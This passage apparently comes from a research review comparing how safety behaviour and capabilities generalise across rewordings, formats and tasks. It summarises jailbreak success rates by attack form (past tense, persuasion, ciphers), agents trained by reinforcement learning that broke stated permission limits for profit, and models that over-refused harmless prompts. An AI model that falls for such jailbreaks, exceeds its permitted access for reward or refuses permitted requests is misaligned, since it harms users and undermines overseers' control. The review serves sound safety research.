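In the last setting, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters imitated GPT-5.2 on office tasks such as creating a customer account. In one version, the teacher also had to take safety steps, such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. Both versions of the agent learned the training tasks about equally well, but only the one with the safe teacher did much worse on new tasks.

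This is good evidence that safe behaviour can be harder to transfer when an agent learns by imitation. But the errors measure disagreement with the teacher rather than harm, and the researchers did not test other ways of learning, such as trial and error.

### From new tasks to new wordings

The theory does not deal with wording. A paraphrase describes the same task, so the right action stays the same however sharply actions depend on tasks. The argument could still apply if rewording slightly shifts a model's internal representation of the task. A shift of size δ can change the action by up to the Lipschitz constant times δ, so if safe behaviour has a larger constant, the same shift could disturb it more.

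But refusal doesn't always depend sharply on the details of a request. A model should refuse a blatantly harmful request and everything close to it, so the right response changes only near the boundary between harmful and harmless. In many capability tests, the right answer depends more on small details. For example, changing one number in a GSM8K problem usually changes the answer. The theory compares doing a task safely with doing the same task carelessly, so it gives no reason to expect refusal to be more sensitive to rewording than arithmetic is.

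### More refusals, or reasoning about safety

One test of the coverage explanation is whether training on more ordinary refusals helps. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets. The small one had 800 harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 ordinary instructions, and the large one had 5,000 and 30,000. They also used the same harmful requests to train a model to reason about safety before answering. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to unsafe replies.

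| Form of request | Refusals, small dataset | Refusals, large dataset | Safety reasoning, large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 66.0 | 50.0 | 17.0 |
| Persuasive rewording | 84.0 | 92.0 | 44.0 |
| Known jailbreak prompts | 31.5 | 45.5 | 4.0 |
| Cipher | 50.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |

The larger set of refusals made the model safer on direct and past-tense requests but less safe on the other three forms. This broadly fits the coverage explanation, which predicts little benefit from more examples of the same kind. But harmful requests also fell from 24% to 14% of the dataset, so the model was trained on relatively more examples of complying.

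To create the reasoning data, the researchers gave GPT-4o written guidelines for considering a request in several steps, reflecting on its reasoning and scoring its safety. They kept only replies that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then removed the guidelines from the prompts, so the trained model had to reason this way without them.

The average score on five tests of coding, mathematics and tool use was 51.4 after this training, compared with 49.1 after training on plain refusals. These tests don't measure whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

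Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal-trained model already had the knowledge it needed but often failed to use it. When they took the best of 64 replies, the model's failure rate fell from 50% to 20% on past-tense requests and from 92% to 32% on persuasive ones. Some improvement is inevitable with so many tries, and if each persuasive request had an independent 92% chance of failure on every try, only about 0.5% of them would fail all 64. The same requests evidently kept failing, so the model may have lacked usable knowledge for some of them.

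The reasoning model was better at applying a new rule. The researchers tested both models on requests that another language model had repeatedly rewritten. Adding a guideline about fictional roles to the prompt cut the reasoning model's failure rate from 68% to 14%, while the refusal-trained model's rate stayed at 96%.

In a comparison on Llama 3 8B, two methods that act on the model's internal activity cut failures on past-tense requests from 21% to 2%, while safety reasoning cut them to 6%.

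### Changing the order of the examples

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* improved safety without adding data. It trained three models of 8–9 billion parameters, which had already lost their refusal behaviour, to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones. An example counted as easy if the model's own reply was closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Training moved from easy examples to hard ones in three stages, and each stage started from the model produced by the previous one.

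Training with the curriculum instead of the usual random order cut the rate of harmful replies on three unfamiliar benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%. The average success rate of five jailbreak methods fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on MMLU and a test of common sense changed by at most about 3 points, and false refusals on XSTest stayed near zero.

Better coverage can't explain this, because the examples were the same. The curriculum cut the failure rate from 29.7% to 7.5% on types of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, and from 16.5% to 4.4% on the others. Coverage still mattered, since the failure rate remained about 1.7 times as high on the less common types.

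The quality of safety data may also matter. In one widely used collection, a model judge classified 82.2% of the preferred replies as unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of two replies. The researchers removed such pairs before training. Training on them would teach a model to give some answers it should refuse.

These gains came on models that had to learn safety from scratch. The researchers also applied the curriculum to the original releases, but these already had safety training and gave few harmful replies, so there was little room to reduce them further.

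### Teaching reasons instead of stock refusals

The wording of the refusals also affects what a model learns. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided each refusal into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason for refusing. They fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions, varying only what the safety replies contained. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

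| Safety replies in training | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 2% | 39% |
| Varied refusal phrases, then reason | 2% | 55% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 4% | 80% |

Removing the stock phrase made the model more permissive, but also better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The signal-detection measure d′ rises from about 1.8 to 2.6 on these figures. On a second set of harmful requests, unsafe compliance rose from 2% to 6%, but d′ still improved. Without the stock phrase, average task accuracy was about a point lower for Llama and a little higher for Mistral.

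Training can tie a stock refusal to a single word. In a further experiment, Kim and Kim put stock refusals only on the roughly 51 training examples that contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts with "shoot", down from 88%, while its answers to prompts with the other four words mostly changed little. A request to shoot a good photograph could therefore trigger a refusal learned from requests about shooting people.

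These results support a version of the coverage explanation in which training needs varied replies as well as varied requests. But varying the refusal phrases recovered only half of the improvement on XSTest, so explaining the actual harm seems to teach the model something that variety alone does not. The experiment compared harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, so it does not show how often rewording a single request would change the response.

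### Consistency training

Consistency training aims to make a model respond the same way to different versions of a request. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes two forms. In the first, the model replies to a clean prompt and is then fine-tuned to give the same reply when the prompt is altered to include a jailbreak or a cue that invites flattery. The second trains the model to have similar internal activity for the clean and altered prompts.

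The model supplies its own replies, so nobody has to write ideal ones, but the method would also preserve a bad reply to the clean prompt. Resisting a jailbreak or a flattering cue differs slightly from responding consistently to a paraphrase, because the jailbreak or cue adds text to the request.

Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models on paraphrases, but the gains were less reliable on unfamiliar styles, so such training may still need to cover a broad range of styles.

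### Learned safety under new permissions

The best evidence that safety can carry over to new wordings comes from an agent with 4 billion parameters. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned a higher score. For example, the agent could finish more work by sending requests to an outside service, but it was allowed only a limited number. One version of the agent was rewarded only for its work, while another also received a fixed penalty if it broke a rule.

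With restricted permission, the original agent completed 72.9% of attempts safely. Training on work alone lowered this to 25.0%, but adding the penalty raised it to 91.7%. When the researchers gave the safer agent wider permission, it used the extra requests and did more work than the original agent, so it had not simply become more reluctant to act.

The researchers then tested the agents on 24 new tasks, rewording the permissions without changing their meaning. The penalty-trained agent broke the rules for profit less often than the agent trained on work alone, across the wordings and allowance levels. It also broke them less often when each account had its own limit, although training had used only one overall limit.

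Some of the new tasks differed much more. In one group, the rules about evidence and approval changed while the agent was working. The penalty-trained agent completed 89.1% of attempts safely, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on work alone, and both finished all the work. In a separate experiment, agents trained only on software repair were then given a resource-allocation task. The penalty reduced their profitable violations from 45.2% to 27.4%, which still left many.

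Changing the wording or task therefore doesn't always create a gap between capability and safety. But these tasks stated their rules explicitly, and a program could check whether the agent had followed them. Someone making a harmful request rarely states the rule against answering it. The agent also learned from the consequences of its own actions rather than by imitation, which may be why its safety transferred better than expected from the theory's experiments.

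### Training capabilities on varied forms

Training on varied forms also makes capabilities more consistent. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions with the same content. Each format had three paraphrases, and a model had to answer at least two correctly to pass. The table shows results for GLM4-9B.

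| Training | Passed in at least one format | Passed in all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| More multiple-choice questions | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| All formats for a selected 30% of questions | 90.2% | 17.8% |
| All formats for every question | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The training sets in the second and third rows were the same size, so the extra benefit in the third came from variety, as the coverage explanation would predict for a capability. More multiple-choice practice improved multiple-choice accuracy by over 5 points but did not make the model more consistent across formats.

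These formats differ in more than wording, because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. The model passed 24.8% of the fill-in-the-blank questions before training and 32.5% after training on every format. Among the questions it passed in that format, the share it also passed in the other three rose from 49% to 60%. Part of the overall gain therefore came from greater consistency, and part from improvement on the hardest format.

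Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, varied the instructions themselves, training four models on 48 datasets with several prompt templates each and testing them on 11 datasets of unfamiliar tasks. Adding templates generally improved accuracy and reduced variation between wordings, but each new template helped less than the last.

For 57% of the parameters in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions. Sadrieh therefore dropped the smallest fifth of the updates, chose the dominant direction for each parameter and averaged only the updates in that direction. This roughly halved the variation between wordings in the two small models, but somewhat reduced accuracy in one of them. The method no longer had an advantage in two 8-billion-parameter models, which were trained by adjusting small sets of added parameters.

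A consistency penalty worked better than all the other methods on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but worse than training on a single template on both Qwen models. Its benefits transferred poorly to unfamiliar tasks, which is a reason to test safety versions of the method on new kinds of request too.

### How much each side improves

The table compares the main results. The last column is the percentage by which the failure or variation fell.

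| Training method | What it reduced | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reasoning, Wang and colleagues | Unsafe replies to past-tense requests | 50.0% | 17.0% | 66% |
| Easy-to-hard order, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | Harmful replies on new benchmarks | 23.5% | 9.9% | 58% |
| Reasons only, Kim and Kim | Harmless XSTest prompts not answered | 61% | 29% | 52% |
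| Penalty for violations, *Shortcuts and Boundaries* | Attempts not completed safely when rules changed | 46.9% | 10.9% | 77% |
| All four formats, Liu and colleagues | Questions failed in at least one format | 87.9% | 80.4% | 9% |
| Merged updates, Sadrieh | Variation between wordings | – | – | About 50%, small models only |

Safety usually improved more than capabilities did, and often with less added data. The curriculum added no examples and Kim and Kim used 256 safety examples, while training on all four formats quadrupled the dataset. If safety were intrinsically much harder to generalise, we might expect training to improve it less than this.

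But the comparison favours safety in several ways. A model can refuse any request without knowing the answer, whereas training on new formats can't supply all the knowledge a model lacks. Liu and colleagues also required success in every format, which is a much stricter standard than the average failure rates used in the safety experiments. And most of the safety experiments started with models that had simple safety training or none, so there was a lot of room for easy improvements.

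### Which explanation fits better

For changes of wording and format, the results support the explanation that safety training covers too few forms. Varying the grammar of safety examples, matching their style as in SafeStyle, and training on refusals written in an artificial code each removed much of the weakness it targeted. Capabilities also became more consistent after training on varied forms, so narrow training seems to cause similar problems for safety and capabilities.

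Safety reasoning and the curriculum helped without adding new surface forms, so coverage of those forms can't be the whole explanation. Both seem to have changed what the model learned from each example. If a model learns to associate a stock refusal with a few alarming words, more examples may strengthen that association. Explaining the harm gives the model a better chance of learning what the requests have in common.

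The results don't rule out that safety behaviours are intrinsically harder to generalise. Failures remained after every improvement to training, but no experiment covered every relevant form, so poor coverage could explain the remaining failures. The experiments with safe and unsafe teachers are the most direct evidence for intrinsic difficulty, but they changed the task rather than its wording.

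Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by teaching one model a new refusal rule and a new skill, with the same number of examples in the same range of forms. They would then test both in forms left out of training, using items equally far from the threshold for failure. If training coverage explains the gap, the rule and the skill should suffer about equally, but if safety is intrinsically harder to generalise, the refusals should fail more often.
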